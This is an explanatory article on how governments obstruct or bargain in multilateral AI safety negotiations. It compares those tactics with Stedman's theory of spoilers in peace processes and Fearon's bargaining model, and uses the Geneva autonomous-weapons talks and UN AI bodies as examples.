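# Obstruction of multilateral AI safety negotiations: how it works and how negotiators answer it

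## What obstruction of AI safety talks is, and where the talks take place

Obstruction of AI safety talks is the use of procedure, wording or pressure to stop or delay an agreement on artificial intelligence that other governments want, or to strip it of substance. The talks involve many states, and most are recent. Speakers brought up AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

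The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened a conference in July with a call for a global system to govern AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government that shares Kratsios's view can stay away from an agreement or bargain for weaker terms, but it is obstructing only if it tries to keep the others from agreeing at all.

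### Obstruction, staying out and hard bargaining

One example of obstruction comes from Geneva in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met to decide how to proceed on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Russian objections over procedural rules forced several formal meetings to be cancelled early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The cancellations left less time to negotiate the text. Outsiders can see such delays, but they usually have to infer the aim behind them, since a delegation may sincerely believe that the chair has broken a rule.

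Declining to join an agreement differs from obstructing it because the other states remain free to agree among themselves. This is true whether the state that stays out has honest doubts or is a free rider that wants rules to bind others but not itself. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. They went ahead although well over a hundred governments did not sign.

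Hard bargaining is more difficult to distinguish from obstruction, because both happen inside the talks and slow them down. One example of hard bargaining is the negotiation of the General Assembly resolution that set up the UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and an annual conference. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement. The United Nations draft of 24 June 2025 applied them to the resolution itself, which would "not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. By the United Nations draft of 17 July, the limit also covered everything the two bodies would do. Whichever governments wanted military AI excluded succeeded, and the Assembly then adopted the resolution with no formal objection.

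"Objector" is the neutral word for a party that refuses a proposed agreement. A holdout is an objector that would accept an agreement but refuses in order to get better terms, while a blocker prefers no agreement to any version the others would accept. Both may use the same tactics, but when the others make a concession, a holdout eventually settles and a blocker finds a new objection. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a state might agree to a treaty on autonomous weapons only if each party may decide for itself which weapons count as autonomous. That state is bargaining over terms, but its condition would let any party avoid the treaty's limits.

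Some resistance to "safety" comes from disagreement about what the talks are for, rather than from an attempt to sabotage them. Renata Dwan was on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she recalled that some developing countries had suspected "safety" was a pretext. They feared that the countries with the technology would use safety rules to keep it from everyone else, as they thought had happened with nuclear technology.

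### What shared safety standards would cover

States negotiate on three fairly separate matters under the heading of AI safety. Frontier AI, which covers the most capable systems and the companies and state laboratories that build them, has drawn the most attention in 2026. On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres proposed a framework of common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The Paris Call, a voluntary text from two weeks earlier, is more specific. Developers that sign it commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt a model, and the text calls for evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

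Scientific assessment also belongs under this heading, because governments that dispute whether a risk exists are unlikely to agree on a limit to contain it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish one summary report a year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the final text of the resolution discussed above, requires that report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's co-chairs went further in their first report and made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the evidence.

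States discuss military AI in separate meetings, largely through different diplomats. The main proposal in those meetings is a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate such an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross statement carried by News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

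### How a negotiation runs

A government that wants a new agreement must first get the subject onto the agenda of a body able to act on it. That body then adopts a mandate, a decision that sets the scope, deadline and rules of the negotiations. Much of the conflict occurs at this stage, because a weak mandate limits every later draft. At the end of their November meeting, the CCW parties adopted a mandate that gives experts two years to develop an instrument and leaves open whether it will be legally binding.

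Drafting comes next, and the UN resolution on the two AI bodies shows the usual order. World leaders decided in September 2024 that the bodies should exist. Diplomats in New York began work on the details in January 2025, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution* recounts. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, followed two rounds of consultation with governments. It was a list of points that had emerged so far, with no commitment to any wording. Several full drafts followed. The Assembly adopted the last of them, a four-page text creating an advisory panel and a two-day conference, on 26 August, eleven months after the leaders' decision.

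A chair or two co-chairs run this process. The chair schedules meetings, consults delegations in private, usually drafts the text, and judges when delegations are ready to decide. Observers are states, organisations or campaign groups that may attend and often speak but have no say in the decision. In the CCW they include the International Committee of the Red Cross and the campaigners who want a ban.

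A state's power to obstruct depends most on how the body makes decisions. Under consensus, a text is adopted without a vote if no party formally objects. This differs from unanimity because a state that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent, but a single formal objection can stop it. In a recorded vote, a majority can adopt the text over objections, and the body publishes each state's position. The General Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, including the one on the AI bodies, but it does so by habit, and any member may ask for a vote. An objector there can prevent consensus but can do little to stop a text that the majority supports. The CCW has no option to vote, so a single objector can block a text.

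A resolution is finished once the Assembly adopts it, but a treaty must still be signed, ratified and brought into force. A government that signs signals its intention to join and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification, which usually follows parliamentary approval, commits the state to the treaty. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions written into it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a minimum participation clause that required five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's own member states. Without such a clause, a state that declines to ratify removes only itself, but a demanding clause can restore some power to those who refuse, because a few of them can keep the treaty from starting for everybody.

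### The forums in late 2026

No single body is in charge of AI safety. The CCW has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. The AI summits are a separate series that began in Britain in 2023. The declaration of the latest summit, in New Delhi, was backed by 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. The next summit takes place in Geneva in June 2027. The newest channel is between only the United States and China. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and on a line for alerting each other to AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

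| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What one objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW (autonomous weapons) | 128 parties; other states, the Red Cross committee and campaign groups as observers | Consensus | Stop any decision, including the mandate and the agenda |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Consensus by habit; a vote if any member asks | Force a vote and oppose the text, but not stop a majority |
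| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | No negotiated decision in 2026; the Co-Chairs write a summary | Little in 2026; in 2027, withhold agreement from planned "common understandings" |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, companies, researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse a voluntary declaration | Refuse to endorse, or ask for softer wording as the price of endorsing |
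| Council of Europe convention on AI | The Council's members and other states that choose to join | Text settled in 2024; each state decides on signature and ratification | Stay out; the others can proceed once they have enough ratifications |
| Summits on military AI | Governments, militaries, companies, researchers | Each government chooses whether to endorse a voluntary text | Refuse to endorse, which leaves the text standing but weaker |
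| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | End it or leave it without content |

Of the forums in the table, only the CCW, which deals with weapons, allows one state among many to block all the others outright. In the other forums, an objecting state has to try to influence the wording, the mandate, or other governments' willingness to go ahead without it.

### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

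The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly resolution on the Dialogue describes it as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share lessons for up to two days a year, on subjects from safe systems and human rights to open-source software. The resolution required only a summary by the two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, so participants did not have to agree on anything.

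Attendance at the Dialogue was broad but not universal. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat at the same table. All were invited, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives nearly 170. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first. Most other groups put safety first. Governments would have to negotiate any treaty, so their ranking suggests that demand for one was limited.

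The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the Co-Chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The summary records four areas of emerging convergence, none of which commits a state to limit or test AI. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the risks; the gaps in infrastructure and skills need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

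In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) criticises the meeting for avoiding contentious subjects, including military uses, to prevent disagreement. That may explain why it avoided corporate power and surveillance, but a simpler explanation for the omission of military uses is that the resolution had excluded them a year earlier.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a more serious test because objectors will have a proposed agreement to refuse for the first time. Its Co-Chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The Assembly has not scheduled a third Dialogue, and whether the series continues depends on a review of the Global Digital Compact.

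### No talks yet on a frontier AI treaty

As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that any forum is negotiating a binding instrument on frontier AI. The best evidence is that in Bridgetown Guterres called on states "to begin discussions" on a risk management framework (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), which implies that such discussions had not started. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit itself did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

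None of the closest existing initiatives sets binding limits on frontier models. The French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call set no timetable and no sanctions. The US-China dialogue aims to share testing practices and prevent misunderstandings, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Council of Europe convention does bind its parties, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law across AI in general and sets no specific limits for frontier models. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told a panel in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

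There is no record of anyone obstructing a frontier AI treaty, so the evidence on how obstruction works has to come from related negotiations. The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest. States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. But these talks concern military technology, and states' reasons for objecting may not apply to commercial models.

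Voluntary AI texts, such as the summit declarations, involve the same technology and governments that an AI treaty would. But signing one commits a government to little, so governments would probably fight a treaty harder than they have fought these texts. Older treaties on arms, climate and trade have been through ratification and decades of operation, often with a major power outside. Nothing in AI has a record of that length. But these treaties mostly regulate things that are easier to count or inspect than a model's capabilities, and this difference matters most for remedies that depend on checking who complies.

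## How obstruction by governments differs from obstruction by armed groups in peace talks

Scholars of civil war have a detailed theory of deliberate obstruction, including advice for mediators. They based the theory on cases in which armed groups attacked peace agreements, so a diplomat chairing talks on AI cannot simply adopt the advice.

### Stedman's theory of spoilers

Stephen Stedman, a political scientist at Stanford University, introduced the word "spoiler" to peace research in 1997 with *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, an article in the journal *International Security*. He published a revised version under the same title in 2000. He defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who "use violence to undermine attempts to achieve it". In his account, spoilers exist only once there is a peace process,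 which means that at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement.

E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* describes Stedman as the first scholar to insist that some parties come to peace talks in bad faith. Some scholars at the time held that parties to a civil war break agreements only because each side fears being attacked once it disarms, so outside guarantees should solve the problem. Stedman thought this too simple, because guarantees do nothing to stop a party that never meant to keep its word. He also thought it too simple to assume that every party wants total power, since parties in El Salvador, South Africa and Mozambique had accepted compromises and lived with them.

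He distinguishes spoilers first by their position. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to meet its main obligations. It usually works by stealth, because it wants the process to continue for as long as it benefits. It complies enough to look cooperative while keeping its army fit to fight. An outside spoiler is not party to the agreement, because the others excluded it or it refused to join. Outside spoilers tend to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates or carrying out massacres when the talks make progress.

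Spoilers also differ in their goals. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may make heavy sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its aims, so it commits to peace only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler demands more when the likely losses and risks are low and less when they are high.

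Stedman calls the outsiders who oversee a peace agreement its "custodians". They may be international organisations, single states or groups of states, and in the 1990s the chief custodian was usually the United Nations. He found that custodians used three strategies:

- **Inducement** means giving the spoiler what it demands, which may be protection, material benefits or recognition.
- **Socialisation** means setting standards of acceptable behaviour, such as respect for human rights and for election results, and then using rewards, punishments and persuasion to get the spoiler to meet them.
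- **Coercion** means punishing the spoiler or reducing its ability to do damage. Custodians rarely used force. More often they announced that the process would go ahead with or without the spoiler, which Stedman calls the "departing-train" strategy, or they threatened to withdraw peacekeepers and international support.

Inducement suits a limited spoiler if the other parties can accept its demands. A total spoiler calls for coercion, because custodians can only defeat it or marginalise it until it can do little harm. Socialisation suits a greedy spoiler, which may settle if it gets its limited goals and is penalised for demanding more. Concessions alone would encourage it to make further demands.

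Stedman observed that custodians often turn to inducement without first asking which type of spoiler they face. Inducement worked in Mozambique, where the rebel movement RENAMO had stalled on its commitments and threatened to boycott the election. The UN met its costly demands in 1993 and 1994, and RENAMO took part, accepted defeat and disarmed. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA went back to war after losing an election in 1992. Mediators still offered it a role in negotiations, and about 300,000 people died in the renewed war.

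### Cambodia and Rwanda

The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia is one of Stedman's examples of a spoiler that custodians managed. The communist movement, which had ruled the country in the 1970s, signed the Paris peace accords of 1991 but then refused to demobilise its soldiers and boycotted the planned election. The custodians used the departing-train strategy. They treated the movement's demands as illegitimate and went ahead with the election, which gave the Khmer Rouge a deadline for joining and would change the political situation whether it joined or not. The peace process survived the movement's resistance. Stedman adds that this strategy may require actively protecting the parties that cooperate, since a spoiler left behind can still attack them.

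In Rwanda the custodians failed. President Juvénal Habyarimana had signed the Arusha accords to end the country's civil war but did not carry them out, partly because he feared that his own followers would attack him. The UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he complied. The threat put pressure on him, but it emboldened another spoiler, the CDR, a party of extremists who had belonged to his regime. The CDR rejected the accords altogether and did not want the peacekeepers to stay. In 1994 Hutu extremists launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

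Stedman concludes that the custodians' conduct made the crucial difference between success and failure. He calls his findings provisional, and they rest on a handful of cases. The spoilers in those cases also differed in strength and foreign support, so it is hard to tell how much the custodians' strategy contributed to each result.

### Criticisms of the theory

A mediator who follows Stedman's advice has to know a spoiler's type before choosing a strategy, but the clearest evidence of type is what the party does later. Karin Aggestam raises this problem in a chapter of *Challenges to peacebuilding* (2006), edited by Newman and Richmond, arguing that it is hard to tell deception from competitive bargaining, in which a party uses threats and escalation to win concessions. A negotiator may consider himself tough but honest while the other side is sure he is lying. Escalation can also wreck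 talks that neither side meant to wreck. One of her examples is the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. After the Camp David summit of 2000 failed, many Israelis and Americans took his conduct as proof that he had never negotiated in good faith.

Stedman accepted that diagnosis is uncertain, and he wrote his study partly to make policymakers aware of this. In an earlier work that Aggestam quotes, he warned that mediators who have invested time and reputation in a settlement tend to blame violations on fear. If they admit that a party is insincere, they usually assume that it wants better terms rather than the end of the settlement. This warning may help mediators notice their own bias, but it does not give them a test that works in advance.

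Another criticism is that groups change type. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007), argue that a party's demands depend largely on its relative power and the opportunities this creates. A group that seems to have limited aims may just be weak. Marie-Joëlle Zahar, in her chapter of the Newman and Richmond volume, argues that groups already in a peace process return to violence only when their reasons for accepting peace no longer hold. They may have found a foreign patron or a new source of money, or the custodians may have alienated them. Syria, for example, oversaw the settlement in Lebanon and used heavy-handed tactics even against insiders who wanted a say in the process.

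Stedman's theory allows for some of this. The greedy type changes its goals by definition, and he thought even a total spoiler could change if its extremism came from its leader and that leader was replaced. He notes that a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith. But if a party's goals change with the losses and opportunities it faces, a mediator will probably learn more by tracking those than by classifying the party.

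Newman and Richmond argue that calling a group a spoiler may serve the political agenda of its opponents or of outside powers. International sponsors tend to promote similar settlements, built around elections, human rights and free markets, and to regard anyone who resists as a spoiler, even where the terms favour one side. In their policy brief *The Impact of Spoilers on Peace Processes and Peacebuilding* (2006), they add that an imposed or badly designed process can cause spoiling. They prefer to describe spoiling as a tactic that any party might use. Guidance from the London School of Economics likewise recommends using "spoil" as a verb for behaviour rather than "spoiler" as a noun for a group, because labels affect how outsiders analyse a conflict and whom they can reach.

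This criticism does not mean that every party is open to compromise. Newman and Richmond themselves say that some groups have clear incentives to keep fighting. They propose that a party's tactics are acceptable as long as the party does not question the peace framework as the final outcome. This rule is workable when the framework is fair and most parties have accepted it, but much less useful when they are still arguing over what the framework should be.

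Newman and Richmond also extend the concept of spoiling to governments and non-violent methods. They cite Greek Cypriot policy towards the Annan Plan, a 2004 UN proposal to reunify Cyprus, as an example of spoiling by a state. This brings the concept closer to ordinary diplomacy but makes spoiling harder to identify. Nathalie Tocci, who wrote the volume's chapter on Cyprus, found that spoiling there differed from normal politics only in degree.

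### Armed groups and governments compared

Most obstruction of AI talks happens earlier than anything Stedman's theory describes. His inside spoilers sign an agreement and then break it. No government has yet promised in a treaty to limit frontier AI, so for now governments fight over whether to negotiate, what the mandate should be and what the drafts should contain. The closest thing to a prior commitment is the mandate on autonomous weapons that the CCW parties adopted in November 2026. A party that accepted that mandate and then kept the experts from working would be going back on a decision it had joined, but not breaking a treaty.

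#### Violence and the right to refuse

When an armed group obstructs peace talks, its violence helps to identify it as a spoiler in Stedman's sense and gives custodians grounds for punishing it. A government that refuses a treaty is exercising a legal right, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Where decisions require consensus, it can also veto them. Whatever its motive, Russia based its procedural objections in Geneva on rules that every party had accepted.

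Armed groups can sometimes gain a veto too, but it comes from how the other side responds to them. Aggestam notes that when leaders vow not to negotiate while violence continues, they let violent groups decide when talks can proceed. Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin refused to give them that power and continued talks with the Palestinians after terrorist attacks. A chair of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) cannot withhold a veto from an objector in this way, because the convention's rules grant it.

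Socialisation is also harder because governments can legally refuse a treaty. Custodians of a peace agreement can point to standards that the parties accepted when they signed it, but governments have no comparable agreement on frontier AI. A chair can insist on the rules of the meeting but has little basis for telling a government that it ought to want a treaty.

#### A faction and a recognised state

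Many armed groups value peace talks because taking part brings them recognition. In the Israeli-Palestinian talks in Washington in 1992 and 1993, according to Aggestam, both sides used the talks primarily for publicity, and the Palestinians used them to put their demand for self-determination on the international agenda. Mediators can therefore offer recognition as a reward or withhold it. An established government is already a member of the UN and, in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a party with full rights, so a chair cannot use recognition to win it over.

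Peace mediators also have some choice about whom to invite. John Darby, whose work Aggestam discusses, recommends "sufficient inclusion", which means bringing in the groups that could destroy the process by violence. The British and Irish governments took a similar approach in Northern Ireland in the 1990s, after years of failed initiatives that excluded such groups. Roger Mac Ginty, in his chapter on that process, credits inclusion with much of the reduction in spoiling but warns that attention to violent veto holders can lower the quality of the peace. The chair of a body such as the CCW has no such choice, since every party already has a seat. The organisers of a new forum can choose, but they face a similar risk, because a government they invite to forestall its opposition may weaken the text from inside.

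Like armed groups, governments have internal divisions. Stedman asks whether resistance comes from the leader or, as it partly did in Rwanda, from the followers, and the same question is useful for governments. An election may remove an objection that is a president's personal view, but a new president may change little if ministries, the legislature and domestic companies all share the objection.

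#### A ceasefire and continuing AI development

When peace talks collapse, fighting may resume, and the parties suffer. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, argues that the best moment for talks is a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither side can win alone and the deadlock hurts both. When AI talks collapse, the parties suffer no such immediate harm. Companies and state laboratories continue working as before, and a country that leads in the technology may expect to gain from the delay.

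A closer parallel in peace negotiations is a strong party that keeps talking to gain time. Aggestam gives the example of Yitzhak Shamir, the Israeli prime minister who agreed to attend the Madrid peace conference in 1991. By her account, he admitted after losing office that he had accepted mainly to avoid American pressure, and that he had intended to prolong the negotiations indefinitely while Israel settled half a million people in the West Bank. He could obstruct the talks without walking out or using violence. A government that wanted to protect its lead in AI could likewise attend every meeting and agree to further study while its developers kept working.

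Supporters of an AI agreement have one advantage over peace mediators, because they can reject a bad text without risking an immediate return to war. Mediators often make concessions because they fear that risk. Delay still does harm if AI systems become more dangerous in the meantime, but the amount of harm is uncertain and governments disagree about it. A serious accident might persuade an objecting government that the status quo harms it too, but a chair cannot plan a negotiation around that possibility.

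#### Custodians and chairs

The custodians in Stedman's cases came from outside the conflict and often had troops, money or both. NATO, for example, carried out air strikes against the Bosnian Serbs in 1995. The chair of an AI negotiation has only a timetable and a draft to work with, and depends on the cooperation of all the parties, including those that object. The chair also has no outside power to call on, because the states with the most influence over AI are parties to the talks.

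Stedman also found that a custodian's success depended on building a coalition, the resources its members contributed, and whether they agreed on the legitimacy of the spoiler's demands. A coalition of governments could meet some of these conditions in AI talks. But its members would also be negotiating for their own interests, and the objector could try to divide them by offering each a different concession.

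#### Defeating an objector or going ahead without it

Stedman advises defeating or marginalising total spoilers. Negotiators cannot defeat a major power to get its signature on an AI treaty, so they can only marginalise it, and the departing-train strategy is the obvious model. Willing states can use this strategy where the rules let them proceed without the others, as the signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement did, but not under the CCW's consensus rule.

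Even where willing states can proceed without an objecting government, that government may benefit from staying outside an AI agreement, because its developers would avoid limits that apply to their competitors. The Khmer Rouge, by contrast, stood to lose from an election that would go ahead without it. Proceeding without such a government puts pressure on it only if it loses something by staying outside, such as access to a market or a say in technical standards.

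### What carries over to AI talks

Stedman's advice to diagnose the type of spoiler before choosing a strategy is useful in AI talks. A holdout is somewhat like his limited spoiler, because the right terms can satisfy it. A blocker is closer to his total spoiler, although it may not want total power and may only want to keep one technology free of international rules. If negotiators mistake a blocker for a holdout, they may weaken the text to please it and still have no agreement. The opposite mistake may lead them to go ahead without a party that might have joined.

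The criticisms of Stedman suggest that negotiators should diagnose a particular objection at a particular time, and revise the diagnosis when the objector's government, its opportunities or what it stands to lose changes. They can test the diagnosis by seeing how the objector responds to offers. They should also consider whether their own draft is causing the problem. A developing country that fears losing access to technology has a grievance that better wording might resolve, and treating the country as a blocker could turn a limited objection into a lasting one.

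Newman and Richmond found that spoiling peace talks often works. It can delay the process, draw attention to a group's interests and win it further concessions, partly because outside sponsors do not want their efforts to fail. The chair of an AI conference who wants an agreed text may be similarly tempted to make concessions. If an objector wins weaker wording on the final night and still does not support the agreement, other delegations have a reason to do the same next time. A concession is safer when the objector has to commit to the text in return.

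Rwanda shows why negotiators should also consider how a move aimed at one objector will affect the rest. A threat to end the talks might persuade a holdout to settle, but it would suit a blocker and punish the governments that had cooperated. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a concession that satisfied one of the powerful objectors might not have moved the others.

Negotiators in AI talks cannot use force against an objector, as is possible in peace talks, or rely on an outside custodian to protect an agreement. Other governments can press an objector only through what they are willing to offer it, withhold from it or do without its participation. The word "spoiler" is also a poor fit for a government that refuses a treaty, since Stedman reserved it for those who use violence. Using it in a negotiation would be an accusation, and could make a government that was still open to an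 agreement less willing to bargain.

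## Finding out why a government objects

Governments refuse a draft agreement for different reasons, and the reason determines what might change their answer. Since they do not always give their real reasons, a chair has to compare what a government says with what it stands to gain or lose.

### What each objector stands to gain

Suppose a group of governments is negotiating a limit on advanced AI. Each government faces three possible outcomes: it joins a deal, it stays out while the others make a deal, or nobody makes a deal. The table gives invented numbers for what each outcome would be worth per year to three objectors.

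| Objector | Joining on present terms | Staying out of a deal others make | No deal | A year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 2 | 5 | 0 | Loses 5 |
| Blocker | 1 | 2 | 4 | Gains 2 |
| Holdout | 3 (5 on better terms) | 1 | 0 | Loses 3, which better terms may repay |

The free rider does best when the others accept limits and it does not, because it shares in the safety while its developers compete against restrained rivals. Its worst outcome is no deal, so it has no reason to block. It will decline to sign and hope that the others finish quickly. If they refuse to go ahead without it, it must choose between joining, with a payoff of 2, and no deal, with a payoff of 0, so it joins.

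The blocker could also stay out, but a deal among the others would still hurt it. Its companies might lose customers in countries that require the new safeguards. It might face stigma for rejecting them, or a norm it never accepted might begin to shape what its own voters and allies expect. These losses would lower its position from 4 to 2, so it tries to stop the deal. Even if the others eventually succeed, each year of delay keeps the blocker at 4 instead of 2.

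The holdout would sign the present draft if it believed no better offer was coming, since 3 a year is the most it can get without new terms. It refuses because it hopes to get 5 a year. Whether this makes sense depends on how long the agreement will last. If the agreement expires in two years and the holdout spends one of them winning better terms, it gets 5 in total, compared with 6 for signing at once. If the agreement expires in ten years, the same one-year delay brings it 45, compared with 30 for signing at once. In the ten-year case, the holdout would gain from any delay shorter than four years.

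### Keeping a lead and gaining time

The country that is ahead usually loses the most from a limit that applies equally to everyone, because it gives up an advantage the others never had. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes this motive to the leading developers of AI weapons, reporting that Russia and the United States, among others, want more freedom to develop them.

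Delay helps a leading state whose capability is growing, because any later agreement will start from a larger lead. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the United States wanted the next stage to last five years and eventually accepted two. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The American request does not prove that the United States wanted time to develop weapons, since a government may also want more time because it does not yet know what the technology will do.

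An older case shows how hard it is to identify a government's motive, even with access to its own papers. In 1955 the United States proposed "Open Skies", under which the two superpowers would have allowed flights over each other's territory. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recounts that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported the proposal as a way to divert public pressure for arms control. The United States was doing well in the arms race, and Dulles wrote in a memo that the bargaining power this gave it "should not be cheaply relinquished".

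The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unconstrained arms race to any agreement they could reach with Moscow, which would make them blockers. Fearon argues that Dulles and President Eisenhower were instead holding out. They found the race costly, but they expected the Soviet economy to give way first and a better settlement to follow. A chair who sees only the refusal has much less evidence than either scholar had for judging which explanation is right.

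### Why a long-lasting deal is harder to settle

Many scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation. Fearon accepts that this helps states keep an agreement, but argues that it can also make the agreement harder to reach, because the terms will matter for longer.

His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one concedes, and both go without the benefits of a deal while they wait. Once they agree, they have to enforce the deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

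Let x be the yearly value to one state of its favourite deal and y the yearly value to it of the other deal. Let r be the rate at which leaders discount the future, so that a low r means they care almost as much about later years as about this one. Winning the contest is then worth (x − y)/r today. As r falls, the prize grows, and a state loses less by conceding next year instead of now. Both states therefore hold out longer. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is:

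(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

c₁ and c₂ are each state's yearly cost of having no deal, on a scale where the two states' yearly benefits from a deal add up to 1. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 percent. The average delay is one year, and the states have about a 63 percent chance of settling within that year. If r were 5 percent, the average delay would be two years.

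Fearon also considers states that do not know how much the lack of a deal hurts the other side. The state that is hurt less holds out longer, and its willingness to wait shows the other side how strong its position is. In such a contest, a long refusal does not mean that the state wants the talks to fail.

Trade negotiations partly support this. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. Deadlines the negotiators set themselves had been largely useless. In the later Uruguay Round, however, the United States and the European Community let even deadlines set by Congress pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies.

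The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually offer a compromise. Fearon acknowledges that models with a full range of offers make no clear prediction about delay. When the parties know each other's positions, such models usually predict immediate agreement. He also had no good measure of how much leaders discount the future, so his cases illustrate the argument more than they test it. In later work, Tingley also finds that a longer future can leave the parties collectively worse off.

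If the argument is right, a permanent treaty on frontier AI would give governments a strong reason to fight over its terms. They might agree on a temporary treaty faster, unless they expected it to become the model for permanent rules. But they would have less reason to comply with a temporary treaty, because they would have less future cooperation to lose.

### Fear of cheating and distrust of inspectors

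A government may want limits on AI and still refuse them because it expects its rivals to cheat. If it complied while a rival secretly kept developing AI, it could fall behind before discovering the violation. In Fearon's model, an agreement is more likely to hold if states can detect cheating quickly and gain little from it in the meantime.

If governments expect every agreement to fail in this way, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will then discuss how to make monitoring work, sign vague texts for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. The voluntary declarations on AI fit this prediction, but they would look much the same if the governments did not want limits.

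Inspection can reassure governments that others aren't cheating, but it makes the inspected government worry about spying. During the Cold War the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and the United States said that it could not trust arms limits without them. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared them to a mouse that nobody could keep away from a piece of cheese in the same room.

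The two sides made progress where they could check compliance from outside. Each could detect the other's nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which helped make the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 possible after years of argument over inspections for a complete ban. Satellites later allowed them to negotiate limits on missiles without inspectors on the ground. AI is harder to check from outside. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what a model trained there can do, and an inspector who can examine the model may learn secrets that a competitor wants.

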